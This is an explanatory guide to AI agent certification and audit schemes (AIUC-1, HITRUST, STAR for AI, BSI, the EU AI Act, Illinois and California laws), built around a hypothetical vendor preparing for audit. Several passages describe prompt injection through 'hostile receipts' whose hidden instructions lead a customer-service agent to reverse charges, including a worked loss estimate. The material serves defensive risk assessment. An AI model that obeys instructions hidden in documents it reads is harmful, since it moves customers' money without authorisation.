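AIUC writes the AIUC-1 standard, runs the tests, issues the certificate and sells the AI agent insurance that certification makes available. In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, Lenny Zeltser calls this chain of incentives the most consequential question about the scheme. He credits the security commentator Zack Korman with the argument that these incentives create a conflict of interest at every step.

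The process Sigman describes creates another conflict of interest. AIUC helps a company close its gaps and then tests the result, so a failure may reflect badly on AIUC's own advice. For this reason, ISO/IEC 17021-1 forbids certification bodies from selling consultancy on the management systems they certify.

AIUC's founders reply that the insurance gives them a reason to be strict, because AIUC would bear the losses on certified agents. This is a serious argument, since the rating agencies that Zeltser compares AIUC with had no money at stake in the bonds they rated. An insurer also learns from claims which failures do damage, and could use that to improve its tests.

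The strength of the reply depends on the insurance. Suppose AIUC earns $20,000 from certifying an agent with a weakness that raises the yearly chance of a $1 million claim from 1% to 4%. Expected claims then rise by $30,000 a year.

| Insurance arrangement | Extra cost to AIUC | Result for AIUC of certifying the weak agent |
|---|---|---|
| AIUC insures the agent at its usual price and pays every claim in full | $30,000 | Loses $10,000 |
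| Only one in three certified vendors buys the insurance | $10,000 on average | Gains $10,000 |
| AIUC pays a fifth of each claim and other insurers pay the rest | $6,000 | Gains $14,000 |
| AIUC adds $30,000 to the premium | Nothing | Gains $20,000 |

The founders' claim holds in the first row. In the second, most vendors hold the certificate without the insurance, so AIUC has less to lose from certifying a vendor that should have failed. The third row matters because underwriting companies often select and price risks for larger insurers that pay most of the claims. If AIUC works this way, it has little of its own money at stake, although those insurers might drop it if claims were high.

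The last row is the hardest for the founders to answer. An insurer needs to know how risky an agent is, but it doesn't have to refuse a risky one. After a poor test result, AIUC could protect itself by charging Pellworth more or excluding certain losses, and still issue the certificate. The bank would then see the same certificate that a much safer agent gets.

Insurance also works badly against a failure that hits many agents at once. Suppose AIUC insures 50 agents built on the same rented model, each for $1 million at an annual premium of $40,000. It collects $2 million a year, but if a new attack works on all of them, the claims could reach $50 million. AIUC warned the Financial Stability Board that relying on a few assurance providers or testing methods can create "correlated false confidence". This warning also applies to AIUC-1, which has a single tester.

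Although a vendor can choose its AIUC-1 auditor, it can't choose its tester. Plants in Gujarat that could hire their own auditors got lenient readings, but Pellworth can't look for a more lenient tester without leaving the scheme. The standard comes from a consortium that, according to Schellman, includes more than 60 security leaders from large companies. Those companies buy AI agents, so the leaders have reason to want strict requirements, but they don't decide who passes.

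The insurance therefore gives AIUC some reason to be strict, though probably not enough for a buyer to rely on. AIUC could easily strengthen its case by publishing how many certified agents it insures, what share of each claim it pays, and how many applicants fail. It could also let another firm repeat a random sample of its tests, as the engineers did in Gujarat. Until then, the bank could ask Pellworth whether AIUC insures this agent, for how much and with what exclusions. An exclusion for losses from prompt injection, for example, would be useful information that the bank can't get from the certificate.

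### What the AICPA's involvement changes

The AICPA, which sets the rules for SOC 2 reports, announced an assurance offering with AIUC in October 2026. The partners present it as an independent review of the business risk from AI systems and agents (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (The Professions Cloud, 2026) describes it as a combination of SOC 2 and AIUC-1 for AI agents. The Journal of Accountancy reports that the offering is still a pilot.

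For Pellworth, the main attraction would be a single engagement that covers both its ordinary controls and its agent. An auditor could use some of the same evidence for both, such as access records, and the bank would get both sets of answers together.

The AICPA's support may also make AIUC-1 more acceptable to buyers who have never heard of AIUC, but it does less to change who checks the auditors. The accounting profession's own checks usefully supplement AIUC's accreditation, but Schellman and Sensiba were already accounting firms and so already subject to them. Sensiba's announcement, two weeks after the AICPA's, still named AIUC as both the accrediting body and the company that runs the technical tests, so the conflict of interest is much the same as before.

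The partnership also doesn't add hostile receipts to SOC 2 itself, whose criteria the AICPA is revising separately.

A bank that receives the combined result should check which statements the accountant has signed. If the accountant's opinion covers only the SOC 2 part, the bank still depends on AIUC for everything about attacks on the agent, which the phrase "assurance certification" makes easy to miss.

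### HITRUST's AI Security Certification

HITRUST is an American organisation that began by certifying how health-care companies protect data. It offers its AI Security Certification as an addition to its ordinary security certifications, so Pellworth would also need one of those. An outside firm approved by HITRUST carries out the assessment. HITRUST then reviews the firm's work and issues the certificate, which lasts one or two years depending on the certification it accompanies.

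HITRUST, like AIUC, approves its own assessors. It does check every assessment before issuing a certificate, which should catch missing evidence and careless scoring. But a reviewer can't tell from the file whether the agent would behave differently if someone tried the attack again.

HITRUST's draft wording requires a company to assess the security of its AI system, for example through penetration tests or red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. The company must do this before deploying a new model, before deploying new or significantly changed infrastructure, and at least once a year after that. It must then deal with the risks the tests reveal.

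Under this requirement, the company arranges the tests and the assessor looks for evidence that they took place and led to action. Pellworth could therefore choose a tester the bank trusts or a cheap one, and it would also decide what to test. The examples in the requirement are poisoned data and model inversion, so the bank would have to ask whether Pellworth had also tested the system with hostile receipts.

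The rule on new models could help the bank more than a yearly date, if "new" includes updates. Pellworth may say that a monthly update from its developer only makes small improvements to the same model. The bank could settle this by listing in its contract the changes that require another test.

Another draft HITRUST requirement asks a company that produces its own models to consider whether its training data needs further measures to make them resist poisoning and evasion. The company must do this at least every six months and after any security incident. Evasion means crafting an input so that a model misjudges it. At Pellworth, the requirement would apply to the sorting model, which learned partly from strangers' messages. Pellworth would have to record its reasoning and carry out any measures it found necessary, but it could conclude that none were.

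HITRUST's approach suits a company whose customers already ask for HITRUST certificates, which is most likely in American health care. The AI requirements are assessed together with ordinary security, so a weakness such as an open server holding the model's weights is less likely to be missed than it would be in two separate audits.

### STAR for AI and the controls matrix

The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit organisation, runs the STAR (Security, Trust, Assurance and Risk) registry, where anyone can look up the security controls of cloud and AI providers. STAR for AI applies the same idea to AI services. It is based on the AI Controls Matrix, a catalogue that had 243 control objectives in its first version in 2025.

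At the lowest level of STAR listing, a company publishes its answers to a questionnaire based on the catalogue. A higher level requires an outside audit, and the registry also accepts ISO/IEC 42001 certificates. Two companies can therefore both say they are "on the STAR registry" when only one has had an outside audit.

The Cloud Security Alliance has written separate auditing guidelines for companies in different roles, and its *Auditing Guidelines for Application Providers* would apply to Pellworth. Auditors should confirm that the application's controls are independently audited at least every 12 months, and look for records of red teaming or penetration tests by independent specialists. The matrix also calls for independent assessments when there are significant changes or new risks. As with HITRUST, the auditor looks for evidence of tests but does not run them.

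The bank has duties under the matrix too. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Auditing Guidelines for AI Customers* directs auditors to check whether a customer's procurement policies and contracts state which audits its vendors must undergo, and to examine how the customer monitors its employees' use of AI tools. This helps because the buyer causes some failures. For example, if the bank connects Pellworth's agent to its loan system after the audit, nobody has examined that combination.

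Since June 2026, a listed company that holds AIUC-1 has been able to add an AIUC-1 mark to its entry (Cloud Security Alliance, 2026). The mark involves no further testing. It saves the buyer a search, but the buyer still has to find out which agent the certificate covers. The alliance is also a contributor to AIUC-1, so the mark isn't a second, independent endorsement.

### BSI's three schemes

BSI launched three AI assessments on 14 October 2026. Biometric Update's *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management* explains that they assess different things.

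One tests applications built on large language models, such as chatbots and tools that summarise documents. BSI tests the finished application, including the customer's own data, instructions and safeguards, and can measure whether its answers are correct, relevant, consistent with the facts and free of abusive language. The customer receives an evaluation of the application's strengths and areas for improvement. These are measures of quality, with no mention of hidden instructions or forbidden actions, so Pellworth's agent could do well and still follow malicious instructions hidden in a receipt.

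Another scheme, run by BSI, assesses how well a company manages the risks of a particular AI product. A company that passes gets a certificate, a technical report and the right to use a BSI mark. The certificate refers to NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and to ISO/IEC 23894, ISO's guidance on AI risk. Both documents are guidance, so BSI must have written its own criteria for passing. Buyers should ask for those criteria and shouldn't treat the certificate as NIST's approval.

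The remaining scheme covers biometric systems that the EU's AI Act treats as high-risk, such as those for remote identification or emotion recognition. The Act's duties for these systems now begin on 2 December 2027. For some high-risk systems, the Act requires an assessment by a notified body, an organisation that an EU government has designated to do this. BSI doesn't yet have this status, so its pilot can only help a company to prepare. DEKRA, a competing German inspection company, gained Dutch accreditation for the same kind of work in March but has not announced that it is a notified body.

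BSI's accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 doesn't extend to any of the three.

### Choosing a scheme

| Scheme | What it examines | Who tests, and how often | Who approves the assessor | What the buyer can ask to see | When to choose it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIUC-1 | A particular AI agent | AIUC attacks the agent at least quarterly, and an auditor reviews controls yearly | AIUC | Certificate, audit report, latest quarterly results | The buyer worries about what the agent might do |
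| HITRUST AI Security Certification | An AI system and the company's ordinary security | The company tests at least yearly, and an assessor checks the evidence | HITRUST | Certificate, assessment report, the company's own test results | Buyers already accept HITRUST |
| STAR for AI | A company's controls for AI | The company or an outside auditor, depending on the level | Depends on the audit behind the listing | Public entry, any certificates behind it | The buyer wants a first comparison of vendors |
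| BSI performance assessment | The quality of a language-model application's answers | BSI, on the finished application | BSI's own scheme | Evaluation with results | Wrong answers are the main worry |
| BSI risk management assessment | How a company manages one product's risks | BSI | BSI's own scheme | Certificate, technical report | The buyer wants evidence about one product's risk controls |
| BSI biometric pilot | High-risk biometric systems | BSI | EU designation pending | Preparatory findings | The vendor will need a notified body later |

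For Pellworth, AIUC-1 comes closest to answering the bank's question, because it is the only scheme in the table whose owner attacks an agent every quarter. It also gives a single company more roles than any other scheme in the table, so the bank should ask for more than the certificate. Most of the following questions also apply to the other schemes.

1. Which agent did the assessor examine? Zeltser points out that AIUC-1 leaves the vendor to decide what counts as an agent and which one to submit. He warns that a scope as vague as "the agent" usually won't cover what the buyer uses. Pellworth should be able to name the customer-service agent and say whether the sorting model was included.
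2. Which version of the model was running, and has it changed since? If the developer has updated the rented model, the bank should ask for Pellworth's own results on the new version.
3. Which tools and data could the agent use during the tests? An agent that could only read accounts during the tests may be much more dangerous once it can also reverse charges.
4. When was the latest test, and which version of the standard applied? An AIUC-1 certificate reflects the yearly audit, so the buyer has to ask separately for the latest quarterly results.
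5. How many attacks of each kind did the testers try, and how many succeeded? "300 hostile receipts, four obeyed, none of 300 new ones obeyed after the fix" is a useful answer. "Thousands of tests" is not.
6. Which optional requirements did the vendor leave out? For Pellworth, the bank would particularly want to know about human approval of reversals and a way to stop the agent.
7. Where did documents take the place of tests? AIUC-1's two requirements on society, for example, ask a company to "implement or document" its safeguards, and Zeltser advises a closer look at these and at the safety domain.
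8. Who ran the tests, and what else do they sell to the vendor? The bank should find out whether the tester also advised Pellworth, insures it or approved its auditor.

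## Who will require AI audits, and from when

Pellworth would buy any of these certificates because the bank wants one. Lawmakers have also started to require AI assessments, but mainly for high-risk uses in Europe, for the largest AI developers and for suppliers to the US government. Companies can assess themselves under many of the new rules, and California's two new laws regulate auditors but don't require anyone to hire one.

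| Source | Who it covers | What the check covers | Who does the check | From when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, stand-alone high-risk uses such as hiring | Providers | The Act's requirements for the system | The provider | 2 December 2027 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk biometrics | Providers | The same requirements | The provider or a notified body | 2 December 2027 |
| EU AI Act, AI in regulated products such as lifts | Manufacturers | The product and its AI | Depends on the law for that product | 2 August 2028 |
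| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | The developer's safety framework and internal controls | An independent auditor, yearly | 1 January 2028, or 90 days after qualifying if later |
| California SB 813 | Auditors that want a state designation | Their expertise and independence | A state agency | Criteria due by 1 January 2028 |
| California AB 1405 | Sellers of audits tied to state law | Their registration and conduct | A state agency | 1 January 2029 |
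| US defence act, section 1513 | Contractors that supply or host AI | Security of the AI | Undecided | No date |
| US civilian purchasing clause | Suppliers of language-model systems | Protection of government data | The supplier, mostly | 19 October 2026 |

### Europe: companies mostly assess themselves

The AI Act sets its strictest requirements for high-risk systems. Annex III lists the stand-alone high-risk systems in eight areas, including biometrics, employment, education and access to essential services. The provider of such a system must carry out a conformity assessment to show that it meets the Act's requirements, including those on cybersecurity.

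In seven of the eight areas the provider does this itself, as the European Commission's *Article 43* page shows. The Act calls the procedure internal control, and no outside body takes part. If Pellworth built a model that scores people's creditworthiness and sold it to a bank in Frankfurt, it would check the model itself and sign a declaration that the model complied. That is a first-party check, like filling in the American bank's questionnaire, though a false declaration would have legal consequences. The customer-service agent probably isn't high-risk, because none of the eight areas covers routine replies to customers.

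The rules are stricter for biometric systems. A provider that has applied the harmonised standards in full can choose between internal control and a notified body. If the standards don't exist and the Commission hasn't issued specifications to replace them, or if the provider has applied only part of a standard, the provider must use a notified body. The European standards are late. If they are still missing in December 2027, all companies bringing out high-risk biometric systems could need a notified body at the same time, and BSI, an obvious candidate, doesn't have that status yet.

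Manufacturers that put AI inside products already regulated by other EU laws follow the procedure in those laws. Some of these laws let a manufacturer skip the outside assessment if it has applied every relevant harmonised standard. If the product contains AI, the manufacturer can do so only if it has also applied standards or specifications that cover the AI Act's requirements.

A provider must repeat the assessment after a substantial modification. For systems that keep learning after release, changes that the provider planned and documented at the first assessment don't count as substantial. Pellworth could document a monthly retraining of its own credit model in advance, but it would struggle to describe what another developer will change in a model it rents.

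The Commission can replace self-assessment with assessment by notified bodies in the other seven areas, after considering how well internal control has worked and whether there are enough notified bodies. CMMC's shortage of assessors suggests that building enough capacity could take years. The 2026 Digital Omnibus amendments also changed Article 43, but the Commission's page still carried the older wording, so providers should check the details against the consolidated Act.

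The Omnibus also postponed the high-risk duties. It came into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, six days before those duties were due to begin. AKOS, the Slovenian communications regulator, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for regulated products. According to the preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), delays in producing standards and in setting up assessment arrangements in member states made compliance a heavier burden than lawmakers expected. The Pentagon suspended CMMC's outside assessments for a similar reason, but the EU set new dates.

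Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* also describes a grace period for systems already on the market. Under the Act, most of these systems are exempt from the new duties until their design changes significantly. This gives providers a reason to launch before December 2027. Buyers in 2028 will have reason to ask whether a high-risk system has ever been assessed, since it may legally be on sale without an assessment.

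### Illinois: a yearly audit for the largest developers

In 2026 Illinois became the first American state to require independent audits of the companies that build the most capable models. Its law, SB 315, applies to frontier models, defined as those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The heaviest duties fall on developers that also have more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to Cooley (2026). A start-up with $300 million in annual revenue that trained such a model would have some duties but wouldn't need an audit. Pellworth's sorting model is far below the computing threshold.

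Illinois's yearly audits begin on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies if that is later (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Neither California nor New York requires independent audits in its frontier AI law (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

Each large developer must publish a framework that explains how it manages catastrophic risks. DLA Piper (2026) quotes the law as requiring "an independent audit of compliance" with the section on these frameworks, and Skadden adds that the auditor assesses the developer's internal controls. Much of the audit therefore checks whether a company does what it said it would do, as in an audit for ISO/IEC 42001. A developer that promises little can easily keep its promises, but the law prescribes topics that a framework must cover, and critics can point out its weaknesses because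 it is public.

The developer must give the auditor everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of documents it published with redactions, according to the American law firm Wilson Sonsini. The auditor's report describes where the developer complies and where it doesn't, and makes recommendations. The public sees only a "high-level summary", which the developer must put on its website within 30 days, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*.

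The developer still chooses and pays its auditor. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, written before the law was signed, says that the two may have no other financial interest in each other and that payment can't depend on the result. This rules out a bonus for a clean report, but a developer can still replace a strict auditor the following year. In Gujarat, that kind of choice was enough to make pollution readings unreliable.

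Staff may turn out to be the better check. Davis Wright Tremaine describes a duty to run an anonymous internal reporting process, with monthly updates to the employee who raised the concern. An engineer who knows the company skipped a test can report it without waiting for an auditor to notice. In the ILC Dover case, a whistleblower exposed the alleged false claims about security.

Pellworth may benefit indirectly, because its rented model comes from a big developer that could fall under the law. From 2028 Pellworth could read the published summary and pass it on to the bank. The summary would cover catastrophic risks, though, not how the model handles a hostile receipt.

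### How deeply an auditor should look

Two auditors could both follow SB 315 and do very different amounts of work. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show buyers and officials how much assurance an audit provides. Auditors at the lower levels rely more on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about one system, while those at higher levels take less on trust and examine the whole organisation.

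AAL-1 matches the best current practice, and the paper recommends it as the starting point for all frontier AI. It urges the leading companies to reach AAL-2 soon. At this level, the auditor sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and looks at risks across the company. AAL-3 and AAL-4 aren't feasible yet. At AAL-4, an auditor could rule out significant deception by the company.

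Suppose a developer claims that its model refused to help with cyberattacks in 1,000 tests. An AAL-1 auditor might rerun some of the tests on the version the developer supplies. An AAL-2 auditor might also read the original records, interview the testers and ask whether staff use a version without the safeguards. Neither could be sure that the developer hadn't run 5,000 tests and hidden the 4,000 that went badly. This example is hypothetical and doesn't come from the paper, but it shows why the top level is so hard to reach.

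SB 315 gives auditors access similar to AAL-2, but its focus on the developer's own framework is narrower than the audits the paper proposes. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to cover misuse, unintended behaviour, information security and wider social effects such as addiction to AI. They also want auditors to set their own test criteria instead of just confirming results on tests the company chose.

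They also define frontier AI differently, as systems no more than a year behind the state of the art. This definition moves as the technology improves. Illinois's threshold is fixed at 10²⁶ operations, so it will cover more and more models, some of them well behind the leaders, unless lawmakers raise it.

The paper's most useful idea for ordinary buyers is that an audit should list the conditions under which its findings hold, and the findings should lapse automatically when those conditions change. If Pellworth's certificate worked like this, a major update to the rented model would suspend it until somebody retested the agent. The bank would like that, but Pellworth might struggle to sell with a certificate that lapses every month, unless retesting is cheap. The paper's proposal therefore combines occasional deep reviews with automated monitoring and extra reviews after major changes or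 incidents.

Deeper audits also create a security risk, since every auditor with access to a model's internals is another target for thieves. The paper suggests letting only part of the audit team see the most sensitive material, on the company's premises and under strict confidentiality agreements.

To keep auditors honest, Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. It would be modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the firms that audit companies listed in the United States. The paper also calls for paying auditors in ways that make them less dependent on the companies they audit; Gujarat's central pool was one example.

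The paper's 48 authors include staff of METR and Apollo Research, which evaluate frontier models, and of AIUC, which would gain if more companies needed audits and insurance. According to the paper, being an author doesn't imply agreement with every claim. The paper is a proposal that no developer has to follow.

### California regulates the auditors

Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills on AI auditing on 9 September 2026. CIO Dive, a trade news site, describes them as a framework for independent evaluation. Neither requires an AI company to undergo an audit.

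SB 813 lets the state designate auditors as independent verification organisations. A state agency must publish the criteria for designation by 1 January 2028, and they must cover an applicant's technical expertise, methods and independence. According to the signed text on GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), an organisation may charge the company it assesses market rates, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. The agency must also write procedures for suspending a designation, for example after a misleading audit report or a lapse in the auditor's own cybersecurity.

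The agency should avoid duplicate work where it can by accepting existing audits that meet its requirements. A SOC 2 or ISO/IEC 42001 audit might therefore count towards a state-recognised one, but companies cannot rely on this until the agency publishes its criteria.

AB 1405 covers more auditors but requires less of them. The text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) requires a public registry by 1 January 2029. From that date, only registered auditors may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit", which is an audit of the controls that an AI system needs to comply with state law. An ISO/IEC 42001 audit that Pellworth buys only to satisfy the bank would probably fall outside this definition.

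Registered auditors must follow some rules that most private schemes leave to the auditor's discretion:

- The report must describe the audit's limits, including anything in scope that the auditor didn't assess and any important gaps in the evidence.
- Auditors can't evaluate a control that they themselves materially designed or operated for the client.
- Nobody may negotiate for a job with the client while auditing it, or audit work for which they were responsible at the client in the previous 12 months.
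- Auditors must keep the documents behind their results for at least ten years.

AIUC's process has a weak point under the ban on evaluating one's own work, because AIUC helps a company close its gaps and then tests the agent. If AIUC-1 were ever used as evidence of compliance with California law, someone would have to decide whether that help counts as designing the controls.

Licensed accountants satisfy the law's rules on reports and independence simply by following their own professional standards, and the state's accountancy board investigates complaints against them. So audit firms that already issue SOC 2 reports will have little to change.

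Buyers could easily confuse designation under SB 813 with registration under AB 1405. Designated auditors will have met criteria on expertise, while registered auditors will have paid a fee, described their methods and accepted the rules on conduct, without passing an examination. The state must publish a statement that registration is not an endorsement, but auditors must print their registration numbers in their advertising, and many readers will mistake the number for a mark of quality.

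Instead of a registry, California could have tested individual auditors, imposed strict accreditation on audit firms from the start, or waited until there were agreed methods to test auditors on. Strict checks on firms would protect buyers best, but they contributed to CMMC's shortage of assessors. Waiting takes no work but lets poor auditors win clients in the meantime. A registry is a reasonable choice while the methods are unsettled, because it is quick to set up and gives people somewhere to report misconduct. California's registry will still come a year after Illinois's first audits begin.

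Of the duties in the table, only the one for biometric systems can force a company to bring in an outside assessor in 2027, and it begins on 2 December. Justine Gluck, an analyst at the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, expects 2027 to be "the year of the AI audit" (MLex, 2026). Her forecast makes more sense if it is about preparation rather than compulsory audits, because a developer that needs an audit in early 2028 has to find an auditor before then.

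### The American government as a customer

In December 2025 Congress ordered the Department of Defense to write a security framework for the AI it buys. The order is section 1513 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026, reproduced in AGORA's database of AI laws as *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025). The framework covers contractors that develop, deploy, store or host AI for the department. It must address insider threats, data poisoning, tampering, theft, monitoring and incident reporting, and it protects model weights and training data as well as software. Its strictest requirements are to resemble those for national security systems.

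The department must then write the framework into its purchasing rules, but Congress set no deadline for either step. It asked only for a progress report within 180 days, by 16 June 2026. Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI* (2026) notes that CMMC also began with a provision in a defence act and took years to finalise. If the AI framework took as long as CMMC, which needed six years to reach its first self-assessments, it would appear in suppliers' contracts around the end of 2031.

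It could arrive sooner, because Congress told the department to build on existing rules, including CMMC, as far as feasible. That also ties the framework to CMMC's outside assessments, which are suspended. Section 1513 requires contractors to apply the framework's practices but doesn't establish who checks compliance. It also requires the department to weigh the benefits of new requirements against how much they would slow AI development, which gives officials a legal reason to require less.

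The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for civilian agencies, moved faster. It proposed a contract clause on language models in March 2026, revised it in June and issued the final version on 28 September. The clause applies to new solicitations from 19 October, according to The Legal 500's *GSA Finalizes New AI Contract Clause* (2026). The June version could have covered contractors that merely used an AI tool while doing the work. The final version applies when a language model is a material feature of what the government is buying and government data goes into or comes out of the model.

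The clause requires contractors to vet subcontractors that handle government data, but it doesn't require a certificate. The Legal 500's *GSA’s New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) explains that contractors may rely on subcontractors' attestations and existing audit or certification material. A certificate is useful evidence, as it is under the American bank regulators' guidance, but it doesn't reduce the contractor's responsibility.

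If Pellworth sold its agent to a federal agency, the clause would also require it to report changes to the model. Pellworth can only report updates it knows about, so it would need the developer of the rented model to promise to notify it of them. The private bank could ask for the same notice in its own contract, which would help it more than another certificate.

### Where a certificate gives legal protection

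European law gives the clearest protection, but through specific routes. One is to follow a harmonised standard, which gives a provider a presumption of conformity without a certificate. Another is to certify a high-risk system under a scheme set up under the EU's Cybersecurity Act. According to the European Commission's *Article 42* page, the law then presumes that the system meets the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements as far as the certificate covers them.

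The presumption of conformity extends only to what the certificate covers. If a certificate covered a product's logins and encryption but not poisoned training data, the provider would still have to deal with the poisoning risk separately. ISO/IEC 42001, AIUC-1 and SOC 2 aren't schemes under the Cybersecurity Act, so none of them gives a provider this presumption.

California offers something weaker. Under SB 813, if someone sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit followed a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. Suppose a Californian sues Pellworth after losing money because its agent wrongly closed a dispute. Pellworth could cite its audit as a sign of care, but the customer's lawyer could reply that the audit never covered hostile receipts, or that Pellworth had ignored one of its recommendations. SB 813 also rules out liability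 based solely on failing to follow one of these standards, so Pellworth wouldn't lose just because it had skipped the audit.

The frontier AI laws in Illinois and New York expressly bar private lawsuits to enforce them, according to Wilson Sonsini. This protects a developer whatever its audit finds, but it doesn't obviously stop an injured person from suing under ordinary negligence law.

Companies would like more, such as immunity for anyone who passes an approved audit. The argument for immunity is that it would persuade cautious firms to pay for audits long before customers asked for them, but it could also make faking profitable. In the earlier example, faking cost $65,000 a year and brought a benefit of $50,000. Immunity worth another $20,000 would raise the benefit above the cost, and the people harmed would lose their claim as well. California's version is safer until somebody regularly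 repeats the auditors' work.

### What buyers and insurers ask for

Most of the demand for AI certificates will come from customers, but it is the hardest part to measure because buyers usually make their requests in private questionnaires. BSI sells ISO/IEC 42001 audits, and its survey on the standard asked organisations about their own plans, not what they ask of suppliers. Redspin's survey on CMMC and Scytale's billboards about SOC 2 also come from sellers. An independent researcher could get better evidence by searching public tenders and counting how many require ISO/IEC 42001 or AIUC-1 and how many only give points for it.

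The British Department for Science, Innovation and Technology valued the country's AI assurance market at £1.01 billion in 2024. It expects the market to pass £18.8 billion by 2035 if the country removes barriers to adopting AI, which implies growth of about 30% a year for 11 years. These figures cover much more than certificates, and the forecast is not independent, because the government wants the industry to grow.

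Insurers could create demand without any new law. Brundage and colleagues report that insurers have asked for decisions on excluding AI risks from their policies, and urge governments to settle these requests quickly. An exclusion could hurt Pellworth even if its agent never does harm. Suppose the bank's contract requires $1 million of liability cover, and Pellworth's insurer adds an AI exclusion at renewal. Pellworth would then need a separate AI policy. If that policy costs $40,000 a year without a certificate and $25,000 with one (both invented figures), the certificate would save $15,000 a year before any customer asks for it. That would cover only half of the $30,000 it costs Pellworth.

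The paper also recommends that governments require explicit AI cover when they buy from frontier developers. Two of its authors work for AIUC, which sells such cover, so they have a financial interest in the advice. Explicit cover would still help buyers, because a policy that names AI risks has to state its exclusions, which a bank can then read. For now, Pellworth should check whether its existing policy excludes AI before assuming that its insurer will pay for the agent's mistakes.

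## Preparing for the audit

No law yet requires Pellworth to hire an auditor for its customer-service agent, so it can choose its own certificate and timetable. Suppose it applies for ISO/IEC 42001 and keeps its records in a form that an AIUC-1 auditor could also use later. Preparation takes nine steps, and a mistake in defining the scope affects all the other steps.

| Step | What Pellworth should have at the end | Warning sign |
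|---|---|---|
| Set the scope | A short text that names the systems, Pellworth's roles and any exclusions | Sales staff can't tell whether it includes what the bank is buying |
| List AI systems, models, data and suppliers | One register, with a version and an owner for each entry | Accounts pays for an AI service that isn't on the register |
| Assess impacts and risks | An impact assessment and a risk register that management has approved | The register would suit any other software company just as well |
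| Compare practice with the requirements | A list of gaps, based on records | Every answer came from a manager's memory |
| Assign an owner to each control | A person's name beside each control | The owner is "engineering", or one person owns nearly everything |
| Fix the gaps | Working controls, and policies that describe them | The policies are ready but no setting has changed |
| Collect evidence | Dated records from the systems where the work happens | All the screenshots date from the same week |
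| Run an internal audit | Findings, corrections and a management review | The audit found nothing |
| Choose the auditor | A contract that states the scope, the audit days and the accreditation | The auditor offers to write the policies |

### Scope and inventory

One way for Pellworth to set the audit's scope is to follow a single message. The sorting model ranks it, then the agent passes it to the rented model, looks up the account, perhaps reverses a charge, and writes a log entry. Everything the message passes through belongs in scope unless Pellworth has a reason to leave it out. Covering only the agent looks cheapest, but it would leave out the sorting model, which decides how long each customer waits. Covering the whole company would bring in office software that the bank doesn't care about. The operations of the rented model's developer stay outside the scope, but Pellworth's choice,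 testing and monitoring of that model belong inside it.

According to the Cloud Security Alliance, a company with several agents usually starts with the riskiest, which are those that act most independently, see the most sensitive data or would do the most damage if they failed. Manimbo and Sigman expect the final scope to name the company's role, the function the AI supports, and each system and component. Pellworth's scope might read: "Development and operation of a customer-service agent for banks, including its message-sorting model, its account-lookup and charge-reversal tools, and the selection and monitoring of a rented language model."

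For the inventory, OWASP's *General controls* suggests surveying staff about their current AI use, ideas and concerns. The survey might turn up a recruiter who pastes job applications into a public chatbot. But staff forget things, or keep quiet about tools they suspect they shouldn't use. Auditors who follow the Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* (2026) compare a company's list of AI features with its marketing material, product documents and code. Pellworth should make the same comparison before the audit, and check invoices and expense claims as well.

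Under the same guidelines, a company's duties depend on how it got each model. For the rented model, Pellworth has to examine the developer's contracts, certifications and audit reports. If it adjusted that model with its own data, it would also have to secure the data and the adjustment process. Pellworth trained the sorting model itself, so the rules for model developers apply to that model. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* tell auditors to check that they can trace past model changes through evidence. Because the product uses both models, Pellworth needs two checklists.

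### Risks, gaps and owners

Pellworth assesses the effects on customers, then the risks, and records those risks in a register that it will have to show the auditor. The main choice is how to measure a risk. Suppose the agent handles 10,000 disputes a month, one receipt in 1,000 contains a hidden instruction to reverse a charge, and the agent obeys one in 20 of those. If each charge is $50, the average loss is $25 a month. But an attacker who finds a receipt that works will use it again, and doing so on 400 accounts would cost $20,000. The register should record the $20,000 figure, which might also lead Pellworth to add a daily limit of, say, $2,000 across all accounts, after which a person has to approve each reversal.

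When Pellworth compares its practices with the requirements, it can sort them into those that work and leave a record, those that work but leave none, and those that are missing. The second group is often the easiest to fix. If engineers already approve changes to the agent's instructions in a chat channel, Pellworth only has to move the approval into the system that stores its code. Whoever does the comparison should ask for one recent record for each requirement, to avoid relying on managers' memories.

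A company with an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate can adapt its existing risk process, but it has to add AI-specific risks to its risk register. Entries for stolen laptops and unpatched servers don't cover attacks such as a receipt written to manipulate the AI system that reads it.

Each control then needs an owner. HITRUST requires a company to make people accountable for its AI's actions, outputs and decisions. Manimbo and Sigman observe that successful programmes spread the work but have a single accountable person who settles disagreements. At Pellworth, the head of engineering could own the limits on the agent's tools and the head of support could own the review of wrong answers, with one director above both. Some controls belong to other organisations. The developer secures the computers that run the rented model, and the bank decides which of its staff can see the agent's conversations.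 The Cloud Security Alliance has auditors check that a company has divided its controls this way and given its reasons. Somebody at Pellworth should still read the developer's audit reports every year.

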